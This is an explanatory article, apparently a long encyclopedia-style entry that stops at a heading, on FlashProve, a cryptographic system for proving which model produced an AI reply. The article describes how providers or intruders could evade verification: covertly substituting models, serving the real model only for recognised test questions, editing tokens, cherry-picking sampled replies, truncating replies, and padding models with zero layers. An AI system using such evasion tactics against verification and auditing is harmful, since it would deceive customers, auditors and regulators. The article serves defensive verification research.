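# FlashProve: proving which AI model produced an output, for audits, regulation and incident investigation

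## Why is it hard to know which AI model produced an output?

FlashProve is an open-source research prototype for proving which AI model produced a piece of text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it on 2 November 2026. A company that runs a model can use FlashProve to publish a short fingerprint of the model and later issue a cryptographic proof that the fingerprinted model computed a particular reply. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the numbers inside the model, which many companies guard as their main trade secret. Anthropic calls this field "provable inference".

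Proof is needed because most people do not run a language model themselves, but send text to a company over the internet and receive text back. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) compares this with meeting a friend, whom one can see, hear and shake by the hand. A model's reply contains almost nothing that identifies its source.

### The path of a request

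A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, usually a common word or part of a rarer one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a long reply takes thousands of rounds. The software can always pick the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can pick at random, favouring tokens with high scores. Chat services commonly pick at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

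The scores depend on the weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights and the architecture (the fixed plan of arithmetic that uses them) together define a particular model. Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model on which Anthropic tested FlashProve, has about 400 billion weights. Running a trained model on an input to produce an output is called inference. It requires expensive chips with a lot of memory, so a model's size largely determines what a reply costs.

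Suppose an insurance company offers its customers a chatbot. When a customer types a question, the application adds a system prompt, a set of instructions about tone and permitted subjects that the customer usually never sees. It then passes everything to a routing service, which forwards requests to one of several models or providers according to price, speed or availability. The provider is the organisation that runs the model, and may not be the one that developed it. It may add its own instructions before it turns the text into tokens, runs the model and sends the result back along the same chain. Some applications skip the routing service and deal with one provider directly, but in either case the customer sees only the application.

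Every party on that path can change something without the customer noticing, and the simplest change is to use a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as a provider covertly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Its example is a provider that sells access to Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, but runs the 70-billion version. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a test for catching such providers, lists the typical substitutes as an older or smaller model from the same family, or a model from another family.

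A provider can also keep the same model but store its weights at lower precision. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes of memory. Rounding every weight to 8 bits halves that. The rounded model behaves much like the original, but it sometimes scores a different token highest. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a single difference near the start can change the rest of the reply. Many providers declare the format they use. Whether a rounded copy still counts as "the same model" is partly a commercial question, but its cryptographic fingerprint will differ from the original's because its weights are different.

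The text around the question may also change while the weights stay the same. A line added to the system prompt can make the model keep answers short, avoid a subject or favour a product, and the user sees only the effect. Grace Kind, writing on a personal website, separates four things that a customer might want to hold constant between request and reply: the input, the settings that accompany it (such as how much randomness to use), the model, and the output. *TOPLOC*, an earlier method for checking a provider's work, also aims to detect altered prompts and number formats as well as altered models.

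Finally, someone with access to the server, whether an intruder or an employee, could alter the output's tokens after the model has produced them. In a coding assistant, changing one line might be enough to open a security hole in a customer's software.

A provider can switch models without bad intent. Under heavy load, for example, it may move some traffic to a smaller model to keep the service running. Whatever the intent, the harm is the same for a scientist who publishes results about one model after unknowingly measuring another, a case that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* raises. The risk is probably greatest with openly published models, because any company with the chips to run them can sell access to them. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) points out that these third-party hosts often face no strict vetting.

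### Why the reply is weak evidence of its source

Asking a model its name is not a reliable way to identify it. The model computes the answer from its weights and input, like any other output, and has no way to check its own weights. The name it gives depends on its training data and system prompt. A one-line instruction can make a small model give the name of a large one, and anyone who can swap the model can usually edit the answer too, so the right name proves little. A wrong name doesn't prove fraud either, because a model whose training data include many conversations with another company's assistant may give that assistant's name.

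Judging by quality is hardly better, and Anthropic calls it unreliable even where the replies are good. A substitute is worth using only because most requests are easy and it handles them about as well as the original. Models also choose words partly at random, so two replies to one question differ even when the same model wrote both. A careful cheat would also swap only some replies. *API-TAIL* models a provider that sends each request to the substitute with a fixed probability. It identifies a low probability as both hard to catch and economically realistic, because the provider saves money while leaving most replies untouched. If the share is one in twenty, an auditor who sends a hundred questions gets about five substituted answers. A provider that recognises test questions is even harder to catch, because it can use the advertised model only for those.

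An auditor can also wrongly accuse an honest provider. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared services that offered nominally the same model in different declared number formats, and could tell them apart from the visible text alone, in one case perfectly. Different companies ran the services, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the number format and how much from other things the companies did differently. Still, an auditor who compares a service with a single reference copy may find a real difference and wrongly conclude that the provider is serving another model.

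Statistical tests can deal with some of these difficulties, but they use many replies to assess a service as a whole. An investigator trying to trace a single harmful output needs other evidence, which at present is mostly the provider's word, backed by the provider's own records. If the weights are public, an outsider can in principle rerun the model and compare the outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, so an outsider would have to check the calculation without seeing them.

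### Commitments and zero knowledge

Cryptographers have known for decades that this is possible, and a deck of cards illustrates the idea. Alice draws a card from an ordinary deck of 52, looks at it and leaves it face down on the table. She wants to convince Bob that the card is red without revealing which red card it is, so she lays out all the black cards from the rest of the deck face up. Bob counts 26, which is every black card in an ordinary deck, so he knows the card on the table is red but not which red card it is.

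The face-down card is a commitment because Alice cannot swap it once it is on the table, and Bob cannot read it. Alice is the prover, who makes the proof, and Bob is the verifier, who checks it. The proof is "zero knowledge" because Bob becomes sure of the claim but learns nothing else about the card.

In FlashProve, the provider plays Alice's role and the weights take the place of the card. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. It then gives a proof of inference, which shows that those weights, given a particular input, produced a particular output. The verifier could be a customer, an auditor or a court's expert, and would need only the commitment, the input, the output and the proof.

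The technique is a zkSNARK, a compact proof that the verifier can check without repeating the computation. This is essential because a verifier without the model's weights could not repeat it. Checking a proof takes seconds on an ordinary processor, but making one takes many times as much computation as generating the reply.

### What Anthropic released

The Frontier Red Team, a research group at Anthropic, built FlashProve with outside cryptographers. The post lists eight authors: Roy Rinberg and Alex Allain of Anthropic; Alessandro Chiesa, Giacomo Fenzi and Guy Weissenberg of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne; Miranda Christ of MIT; and Rahul Dalal and Ben Mayer, who took part through Anthropic's fellowship programmes. Chiesa is also affiliated with StarkWare, which builds related proof systems for blockchains.

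Anthropic released a technical report, the code and a set of formal proofs alongside the post. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the code as consisting of a prover and two verifiers. The fast verifier is written in C++ and meant for ordinary use. The slow one serves as a reference and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs step by step. The team also used Lean to prove the protocol's main guarantees, including that the reference verifier accepts only the statements it should. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match in every detail, and the prover has not been formally proved correct.

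Claude helped to build FlashProve, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the team turned to Lean for machine-checked proofs partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially. Users have to download Llama 4 Maverick's weights separately under Meta's licence.

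No AI service, including Claude, currently gives customers a FlashProve proof with its replies. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress" and marks the repository as not maintained, so bugs may not be fixed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) reports that the company has not announced a commercial deployment.

FlashProve is easy to confuse with another Anthropic project. In a 19 October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported an internal prototype that does run on production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures have already exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic used to call this project "provable inference" as well. It now prefers "inference verification" because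 it wants assurance about the integrity of its token stream, and cryptographic proof is only one of several ways to get that.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes several uses that Anthropic proposes for proofs of inference. They could help to detect tampered servers, let users verify where a text came from, and help regulators enforce rules that only approved models may run. Regulators might also confirm that chips are busy serving customers, which would help to police an agreement to slow AI development. Constantin adds that independent evaluators could confirm that they are testing the model the public gets, and customers of routing services could check that they received the model they paid for.

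### Three different questions

These uses do not all turn on the same question, and evidence that settles one question may be worthless for another.

"Which model made this output?" is a question about the history of a single reply. An investigator asks it after a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and a company asks it after finding a suspicious line in code from an assistant. This is the question FlashProve addresses most directly, provided the model's provider has published a commitment and somebody still has the exact input.

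Auditors and regulators more often ask which version of a model is deployed, which is a question about a service over a period of time. The answer matters because outside experts' evaluation results may no longer hold if the provider has since modified the model, according to the summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on AI verification that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted. A proof about one reply doesn't show which version is deployed throughout that period, because the provider could use a different model for the next request.

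A teacher with an essay or a newspaper with an anonymous letter may want to know whether AI produced the text at all. There may be no known provider, record of a request or model for a verifier to check, and the absence of a proof is not evidence that a human wrote the text. Marks inside the content suit this case better. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic plans to add an invisible mark to AI text*, reports that Anthropic is adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the text of Claude models released on or after 2 August 2026, partly to comply with new European Union transparency rules. The pattern remains after copying and pasting, so a teacher would not need cooperation from whoever submitted the essay. An auditor would learn little from the watermark about whether a provider has changed its model's weights since the last evaluation.

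## How does FlashProve make and check a proof?

FlashProve works in two phases. In the offline phase, the provider encodes the model's weights to make the commitment. In the online phase, the provider repeats the calculation behind a reply, records the steps and proves that they are correct. The protocol paper is 114 pages long (杨, *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, 2026), but an example with four weights can show most of the main ideas.

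### Whole numbers instead of decimals

AI chips normally calculate in floating point, a format that keeps only the leading digits of each number. Because the chip rounds as it goes, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the software and on how many requests the chip is handling at once. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, as Solberg (2026) argues in *Sable*, a paper on a rival proof system. FlashProve therefore works on an integer model, a version of the model that uses exact whole-number arithmetic.

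Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. This is exact in whole numbers, but the totals grow large, so the model has to scale them down and round them. For example, one step might divide 1,000 by 64 to get 15.625, then round to 16. The prover can show that this is right without any division by supplying the answer 16 and a remainder of 8, which satisfy the equation 1,000 + 32 = 16 × 64 + 8. Adding 32, half of 64, makes the result round to the nearest whole number. The proof must also enforce a size limit on the remainder, which has to lie between 0 and 63. Otherwise a cheating prover could claim that the answer was 10 with a remainder of 392, and the equation would still balance.

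Some steps, such as taking exponentials, have no simple whole-number form. FlashProve replaces them with precomputed tables, and the prover shows that every input-output pair in its record appears in the table. Sable does the same, and its table for one exponential function has more than eight million entries.

The arithmetic also wraps round, like the hours on a clock, because the proof system works with remainders after division by a large prime number. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 15 are the same, and a cheat could pass one off as the other. The prime must therefore be larger than any number the model produces. FlashProve uses a prime close to 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion. Sable's prime is only about two billion, which makes its arithmetic faster, but some sums inside the model come within a factor of two of that, so Solberg had to prove a separate size limit for every kind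 of step.

### Encoding the weights

In the offline phase, the provider encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code, the kind of code that lets a scratched CD play correctly. The code turns a list of numbers into a longer list, and two different original lists produce encoded lists that differ in almost every entry. It uses the original numbers as the coefficients of a formula and calculates the formula's value at many points. For example, two numbers, *a* and *b*, give the straight line *a* + *bx*. Two different lines cross at most once, so if either number changes, at most one entry in the encoded list can stay the same.

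For example, a small model might have four weights, two inputs and two outputs. It multiplies the first input by the pair (3, 1) and the second by (2, 5), then adds the results. For inputs 2 and 1, the output is 2 × (3, 1) + 1 × (2, 5) = (8, 7). The table shows each pair encoded at eight positions, with a false output, (9, 6), in the last row.

| Position *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
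| Weights (3, 1): 3 + *x* | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Weights (2, 5): 2 + 5*x* | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 | 27 | 32 | 37 | 42 |
| Twice the first row plus the second | 15 | 22 | 29 | 36 | 43 | 50 | 57 | 64 |
| True output (8, 7): 8 + 7*x* | 15 | 22 | 29 | 36 | 43 | 50 | 57 | 64 |
| False output (9, 6): 9 + 6*x* | 15 | 21 | 27 | 33 | 39 | 45 | 51 | 57 |

The encoded weights combine in the same way as the weights, so the third and fourth rows match at every position. This lets the verifier check an output with little computation. The provider commits to the first two rows and later claims an output. The verifier encodes that output, picks a position at random, say 4, and asks for the two encoded weights there. They are 7 and 22, and twice 7 plus 22 is 36, which matches the encoded true output at that position. If the provider had claimed (9, 6), the encoded output would be 33 and the check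 would fail.

The false output passes only if the verifier picks position 1, so a single check catches it seven times out of eight. Three independent checks would miss it once in 512 attempts. The encoding matters because it spreads an error to nearly every position. Without it, someone who recalculated a few randomly chosen outputs from a layer of a million would almost certainly miss a single false one.

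### Fixing the encoded list in place

The test fails if the provider can wait for the question and then invent entries that fit. A Merkle tree prevents this. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that produce the same string. The provider hashes the entries at each of the eight positions to get eight strings, then hashes those in pairs to get four, then two, then one. The last string, called the root, goes into the commitment.

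To open position 4, the provider sends the entries at that position and three other hashes from the tree. The verifier uses them to recalculate the root and compares it with the published one. Patel (2026), in *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM*, notes that the size of the commitment does not depend on the length of the list. Opening an entry takes only one more hash each time the list doubles, so a list with a billion entries needs about 30. Patel also proves that no scheme built from a hash function alone can do fundamentally better. FlashProve uses the hash function BLAKE2b.

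A dishonest provider might still commit to eight numbers that do not lie on a line, chosen to suit the outputs it plans to claim. The verifier therefore also needs a proximity test, which uses random positions to check that the committed list is at least very close to a genuine encoding. For long lists, a common method is to fold the list in half repeatedly, using a new random number each time. Folding eventually reduces a genuine encoding to a single repeated value, which almost certainly won't happen with a list that is far from genuine.

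孙 (2026) reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese-language article that draws on Anthropic's technical report, that the provider keeps about 2.15 gigabytes of files from the offline phase. The customer downloads about 6 megabytes once, containing the commitment, a proof about the offline work, and a proof that links the two phases. Both the provider's files and the customer's download can be reused for later requests. The encoded weights would take up terabytes, far more than the provider's files can hold, so the prover evidently encodes the weights again, piece by piece, whenever it makes a proof. 杨 describes the process in the same way.

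### Recording and proving a reply

The online phase usually starts after the customer has received the reply. The provider answers as normal and saves a complete record of the request, and separate hardware later repeats the calculation and makes the proof. Anthropic calls this post-hoc proving. Customers don't have to wait for each proof, but they may act on a tampered reply before any proof can expose it.

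Proving afterwards also saves work, because the prover can process every token of the finished reply in a single pass, while the model had to generate them one at a time.

During that pass the prover records a trace, which contains the intermediate results of the matrix products, the rounding steps and the table lookups. Solberg estimates that a trace contains about 600 billion numbers for a model with 32 billion weights and a text of 16,384 tokens. The prover encodes the trace and commits to it, much as it did with the weights, and then has to show that every step follows from the ones before.

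In the toy example, the verifier could see and encode the output. In a real model, most outputs are intermediate results, which are secret and far too numerous to send. FlashProve handles them mainly with sumcheck, a procedure published in 1992 for checking a long sum without adding it up. Sumcheck suits language models because every number in a matrix product is a sum.

Suppose a prover has committed to the list 4, 1, 3, 6. The total is 14, but the prover claims 15. The verifier asks for the totals of the two halves. The true totals are 5 and 9, but the prover needs figures that add up to 15, so it gives 5 and 10. The verifier then picks a random number, say 3, and merges the halves into a list half as long by taking 3 times the second half minus 2 times the first. It uses −2 because the two multipliers must add up to 1. The merged list is 1, 16, which totals 17. The prover's figures imply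 a total of 3 × 10 − 2 × 5 = 20, so the prover now has to defend a false claim about a shorter list.

The halves of that list are 1 and 16. To reach 20, the prover might claim they are 1 and 19. If the verifier's next random number is 2, the list shrinks to a single number, 2 × 16 − 1 = 31, but the prover's figures give 37. The verifier catches the lie by checking the final number against the commitment. It doesn't need to see the original list, because 31 is a fixed blend of the four committed numbers, and the earlier example showed how to test a blend at a few random positions.

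The lie goes undetected only if one of the random numbers happens to cancel the error. In the first round above, only 0 would have done so. When the verifier picks from more than 2<sup>64</sup> numbers, the chance of this is negligible. Each round halves the list, so a sum with a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. 杨 reports that FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks for one inference.

### Challenges from a hash function

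In these examples the verifier is present and asks questions. A FlashProve proof is a file that a court's expert might open a year later, so someone other than the verifier has to produce the random numbers, and the prover cannot choose them freely.

The usual solution is the Fiat–Shamir transform. At each stage, the prover hashes everything it has committed to and claimed so far, and the hash determines the next random number or the next positions to open. If the prover changes even one entry, the hash changes, and so do the numbers and positions that come from it. The verifier repeats the hashing to confirm that the prover used the right ones.

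This gives a cheat one new advantage, the chance to practise in private. If a false claim has one chance in 512 of passing, the provider can try slightly different versions until one passes, which would take a computer a fraction of a second. A real proof system has to make success so unlikely that no feasible amount of practice helps. FlashProve is designed for 128-bit security, which means a cheat would need about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, a number with 39 digits.

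To check a proof, the verifier's program repeats the hashing, confirms that the figures add up in every round of every sumcheck, compares the opened entries with the Merkle roots, and checks that the result belongs to the stated input and output. It never multiplies by a weight matrix, so an ordinary processor is enough. Razzaq notes that FlashProve relies on hash functions partly to protect the proofs against quantum computers. Many other proof systems use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break.

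### Why a commitment wears out

Every proof reveals some entries of the encoded weights, which can be used to work out the weights themselves. In the toy example, any two entries from the first row determine the line, and therefore the weights 3 and 1. Longer lists of weights can be recovered in the same way, but it takes more entries. Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg calculates that a customer could reconstruct all of them from about 19,000 proofs. A company that used Sable with a secret model would in effect be publishing it, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

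The standard remedy is to append random numbers to each row before encoding it. If the provider appends ten random numbers to the pair (3, 1) and uses a longer encoded list, any ten entries look completely random, but a customer who sees twelve can work out the whole row, including the weights. The random numbers therefore protect the row for only a fixed number of openings. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for a successor system, shows that this limit applies to any hash-based commitment that keeps opening the same encoded list in public. Mixing new random numbers into each proof does not help, because the verifier still has to read the original entries.

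FlashProve can handle several requests together in a batch, and Solberg gives the limit for one commitment as 688,127 batches. The limit applies to batches rather than requests because all the requests in a batch share the same openings of the encoded weights. With 24 requests per batch, one commitment covers about 16.5 million requests, compared with 688,127 if the provider proves them one at a time.

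Whether this matters depends on how many replies the provider proves. At the speed Anthropic measured, one chip would take almost five years to use up a commitment, but a thousand chips would take less than two days. The provider would then have to encode the weights again with new random numbers. This would give the same model a new fingerprint, and outsiders would need a way to link it to the old one.

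Another drawback of hiding is that nobody can check FlashProve's commitment from public weights alone, because it also depends on the provider's secret random numbers. With Sable, anyone can recalculate the commitment from public weights and confirm that it belongs to that model.

### Proving only the experts that ran

Llama 4 Maverick, the model in Anthropic's test, is a mixture of experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router scores 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and sends the token to one of them. A token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights (Solberg's more exact counts are 16.15 billion and 400.7 billion, or 4%). This share is well above one in 128 because every token also goes through a shared expert and the parts of the model outside the experts.

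The commitment covers all the experts, but the trace contains only those that ran, so the work of making a proof grows with the 17 billion weights in use rather than all 400 billion. Including every expert in the trace would take perhaps 20 times as much computation per proof.

The saving would let a provider cheat if the proof did not also cover the router. The provider could send every token to the same expert and never load the other 127, which would save a lot of memory while using only genuine, committed weights. FlashProve therefore also proves that the router chose correctly. In principle, this needs only the tools described above. The router's scores come from a matrix product, and the prover can show that one score is the highest by subtracting each of the others from it and proving that no result is negative.

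The customer does not learn which expert ran, because the choice depends on the router's weights and a long list of choices would gradually reveal information about them. If the proof opened only the part of the commitment that holds the chosen expert, the location of that part would reveal the choice. Song warns of the same problem in *FlashProve-Next*. FlashProve does not try to hide the architecture, so the customer may know that there are 128 experts and how large they are.

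### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic's team ran the prover on 24 processor cores and one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. They took a third party's published version of the model, which has 4 bits per weight, and converted it to an integer model. The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, almost three times what the chip can hold, so the prover keeps them in the host computer's memory and sends them to the chip one segment at a time. Anthropic puts the host memory needed at about 290 gigabytes, and Solberg puts it at about 260.

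Each request was a window of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), including the prompt. This is the longest text FlashProve currently supports. 孙 and Pogorelec report the following main results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Setup, once per commitment | about 39 minutes |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check one proof, 24 threads | about 17 seconds |
| Time to check one proof, one thread | about 21 seconds |
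| Time to make one proof on its own | about 58 seconds |
| Time to make 24 proofs as a batch | about 223 seconds |

A proof is several thousand times larger than the text it concerns, but small compared with the model's calculation, which involves billions of weights for every token. Checking a proof does not require a powerful machine, because using 24 threads instead of one saves only about four seconds.

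Batching requests makes proving about six times faster per token. A batch of 24 requests, each with 1,024 tokens, takes 223 seconds to prove, or about 110 tokens per second. A single request takes about 58 seconds, or 17.6 tokens per second. These times fit a fixed 51 seconds or so per batch, plus about 7 seconds per request. Requests in a batch can share work such as loading the weights and opening their commitment.

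The same pattern suggests that larger batches would add little speed. FlashProve accepts up to 64 requests at a time. For that size, Razzaq cites 123 tokens per second from the project's performance guide, only about 11% faster than a batch of 24. The guide warns that batches of 64 are unreliable on an 80-gigabyte chip. If each request needs about 7 seconds of its own, this version of the prover could not get far beyond 140 tokens per second on one H100, however many requests it combined.

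The speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, most of which may belong to the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt, and confirmed that the model gave it the highest score. The system checked 24 output tokens this way in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. Another test checked every token of the reply, though against a looser standard than the highest score. This took no measurable extra time, because the prover has to process the whole window anyway. The system checked about 39 reply tokens per second in that test, which implies that replies made up roughly a third of each window.

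### What "70 to 95 times" measures

Anthropic's comparison was narrower than the most widely quoted claim about FlashProve, which is that a proof takes 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model. Razzaq's summary, for example, compares it with "plain vLLM inference".

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. Anthropic used it to run Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s, with the weights in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and measured only the prefill stage. Prefill is the stage in which a model reads the whole input in one pass, before it writes anything. For a batch of 24 requests, the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM needed for the prefill of the same requests. At the heaviest load in the test, when vLLM used its chips most efficiently, the figure was about 94.

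Prefill is a sensible comparison because the prover also processes a finished text in one pass. But an ordinary request also involves generating a reply, which takes more GPU time per token than reading. The overhead would be lower as a share of the GPU time for the whole request, and would fall further as replies get longer. Anthropic's figures do not show by how much.

The 72-fold slowdown is per GPU. If 223 seconds on one chip is 72 times the normal amount, then prefill for the same 24 requests normally takes about 3.1 seconds of GPU time, or about 0.4 seconds when shared among eight chips. In elapsed time, the prover on one chip would be almost 600 times slower than vLLM on eight.

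At that ratio, a provider would need 72 to 94 extra chips for each chip it now uses for prefill if it proved every request. If it proved one request in a thousand, in full batches, the extra work would equal 7% to 9% of its prefill computing.

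## What does a valid proof establish, and what does it leave open?

A valid FlashProve proof establishes one mathematical statement about four things that the verifier can see: a commitment *C*, an architecture *F*, a sequence of input tokens *x* and an output token *y*. The statement is:

> When the integer model with architecture *F* and the weights behind commitment *C* runs on input *x*, token *y* gets the highest score.

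In symbols, *y* = argmax<sub>*t*</sub> *F*<sub>*W*</sub>(*x*)<sub>*t*</sub>, where *W* is the secret weights, *t* runs through every token in the model's vocabulary, and "argmax" picks the token with the highest score.

A valid proof is a statement about arithmetic, so it contains no date, server or customer. The provider makes it later, on separate hardware, so it shows what the committed weights produce, regardless of what was running when the customer asked. Song makes the same distinction for FlashProve-Next, whose proofs show that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation, but not which chip carried it out. If a cheaper model happened to choose the same token as the committed model would have, the provider could still prove that token. The customer loses nothing, because the text is the same. An investigator who needs to know what was running on a particular server would need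 other records.

The verifier needs the whole input *x*, which is everything the model read, including any system prompt. A customer who knows only their own question cannot check the proof unless the provider discloses the rest. According to 孙, FlashProve hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts. Song wants a production system to hide system prompts too, since many companies treat them as confidential.

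### How much of a reply does a proof cover?

By default, a proof covers the single token *y*. That is enough when the whole answer is one token, as it might be for a content filter that answers "yes" or "no" or a model that answers a multiple-choice question with one letter.

For a 300-token reply, the provider could make one proof per token, with the reply so far included in the input each time. At the speeds Anthropic measured for batches of 24, one H100 would take about 45 minutes to make the proofs. The customer would have to download 5.6 gigabytes and spend almost an hour and a half checking the proofs.

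Checking every token in a single proof takes far less computation, but most genuine replies would fail if every token had to be the model's highest-scoring choice, because chat services usually pick tokens at random. This is presumably why FlashProve's optional policy of checking every token in a stored reply uses a weaker test, which Solberg describes only as "a looser criterion than greedy choice".

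A looser rule rejects fewer genuine replies but gives an intruder more room to alter them. If a rule accepts only the five highest-scoring tokens, an honest provider that picks at random will sometimes choose the sixth, and a genuine reply will fail. Accepting the top fifty would mostly prevent this, but an intruder would then have fifty options at every position, which may be enough to change a number or delete a "not". A loose rule is better at catching a complete change of model than a small edit. If a substitute's tokens each pass 95% of the time, independently of one another, a 100-token reply passes in full only about six times in a thousand.

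FlashProve does not check the random choice of each token. A provider could generate twenty replies to a question about headache pills and deliver the one that recommends a sponsor's brand. Every token in that reply could still be a plausible choice for the committed model. Sable avoids this by tying the randomness to a number the customer supplies.

A proof also doesn't show that the reply is complete. The test at each position depends only on the text before it so, as Solberg points out, FlashProve accepts a genuine reply that someone has cut short. An intruder could remove a final paragraph about side effects, and the rest would still verify.

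FlashProve can only handle a prompt and reply that together fit into 1,024 tokens, whereas 孙 notes that leading models typically accept hundreds of thousands or millions. A coding assistant that has read a few files is already well over the limit. A provider cannot get around this by proving only the last 1,024 tokens of a long conversation, because the model computes different scores when it is given less text.

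### The integer model is not the model that customers use

The proof concerns the integer model, but providers normally serve a floating-point one. Solberg reports that the best next token differed between FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and at 9.4% on another. Part of the difference probably comes from the 4-bit weights that Anthropic started from, rather than from integer arithmetic itself.

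Even at these low rates, disagreements can add up over the many positions in a reply. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token greedy reply from the 16-bit model would have a 0.932<sup>100</sup> chance, or about 1 in 1,100, of matching the integer model at every position. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths and for two lower rates.

| Positions that disagree | 10-token reply matches | 100-token reply matches | 500-token reply matches |
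|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% (measured) | 37% | 1 in 19,000 | almost never |
| 6.8% (measured) | 49% | 1 in 1,100 | almost never |
| 1% (hypothetical) | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% (hypothetical) | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Disagreements are not independent, because they are most likely where two tokens have almost the same score, and some texts contain many more such places than others. The rate may also be lower for chat replies than for Wikipedia articles, because people wrote the articles and a model's own greedy text tends to be more predictable to it. But it would have to be roughly 50 to 70 times lower before most 500-token replies matched in full.

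孙 reproduces Anthropic's example of such a disagreement, in which the floating-point model gives a cooking time of 7 minutes and the integer model ranks 8 higher. An intruder who changed a 7 to an 8 would cause the same kind of mismatch, so a failed check can't by itself show that anyone tampered with the reply.

An auditor could count mismatches rather than require zero. At a rate of 6.8%, an honest 100-token greedy reply would contain about seven, give or take two or three. If the provider had secretly used a much weaker model, the count might be far higher, and the auditor would notice. But if an intruder had changed one word, which might be enough to plant a security hole in a program, the count would rise only from about seven to about eight, well within the normal variation.

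The provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to its customers, with greedy decoding. Every reply would then match the proof system's computation exactly, and a mismatch would be a real sign of trouble. Serving the integer model might reduce quality somewhat. In Solberg's measurements on Sable, the integer model disagreed with the 16-bit original at 13.7% of positions on WikiText-2, and its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. But Solberg's integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. So an integer model can choose different words fairly often and still answer questions about as well. Solberg notes that FlashProve did not run tests of this kind, so the effect on Llama 4 Maverick's answers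 is unknown.

If the provider keeps its floating-point model, it has to accept a looser check or fail to prove some honest replies. Song argues that these failures also weaken the secrecy of the weights. Each failure reveals that the two models disagreed on a reply, and whether they disagree depends on calculations that the proof is supposed to hide. Song shows that with any failure rate above zero, someone who sends enough requests can learn something that a true zero-knowledge system would conceal. This breaks the formal guarantee, although someone who learned only this would still know far too little to copy the weights.

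A valid proof is much stronger evidence than a missing or invalid one, because an honest provider may be unable to produce a proof if the reply involved random choices, the conversation was too long, or the two versions of the model disagreed.

### From a fingerprint to a product name

The commitment *C* binds the provider to a set of numbers but doesn't contain a model name such as "Llama 4 Maverick". A provider could commit to one model and advertise it under another's name, and every proof would still be valid. Someone therefore has to establish that *C* belongs to model X, version Y, and customers can trust the name only as far as they trust that person or organisation.

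A product name doesn't reliably identify a model. *safety cases we can check together 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow may be different models. It notes that operating system makers can publish a hash for each component so that outsiders can confirm that two copies are identical, and proposes that AI developers similarly include an identity hash in the model ID of every version they deploy. A FlashProve commitment could serve this purpose, although the same weights can have several different commitments because FlashProve uses secret random numbers to create them.

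Even in Anthropic's own test, the commitment was to a converted version of the weights Meta published. A third party rounded those weights to 4 bits, and Anthropic's team turned the result into the integer model that the commitment covers. To accept this model as "Llama 4 Maverick", a customer has to accept both conversions as faithful. Whether they are depends partly on how much change the customer will tolerate, as the disagreement rates above show.

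If the weights are public, an outsider can test the link by repeating the conversion, running the resulting integer model on the inputs from a number of proofs, and checking whether it picks the same tokens. The calculation is exact, so agreement on many varied inputs would be strong evidence that the weights are the same, or at least that they behave the same on those inputs. Only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights can run this test when they are private.

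The verifier needs to know the number of layers and their sizes, so FlashProve does not hide the architecture. This helps a little, because a provider can't simply commit to a model with 70 billion weights and claim it has 405 billion. But an older version of a model, or one trained differently, can have exactly the same architecture. A determined cheat could also pad a small model with layers full of zeros. In a typical language model, each layer adds its result to a running set of values, so a layer of zeros leaves those values unchanged.

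A company that used FlashProve in its present form would have to publish its model's architecture, including the number of layers and whether the model uses experts. This could put off some providers, because companies that keep their weights private often keep the architecture private as well. Song requires FlashProve-Next to hide these details.

### A proven reply can still be wrong

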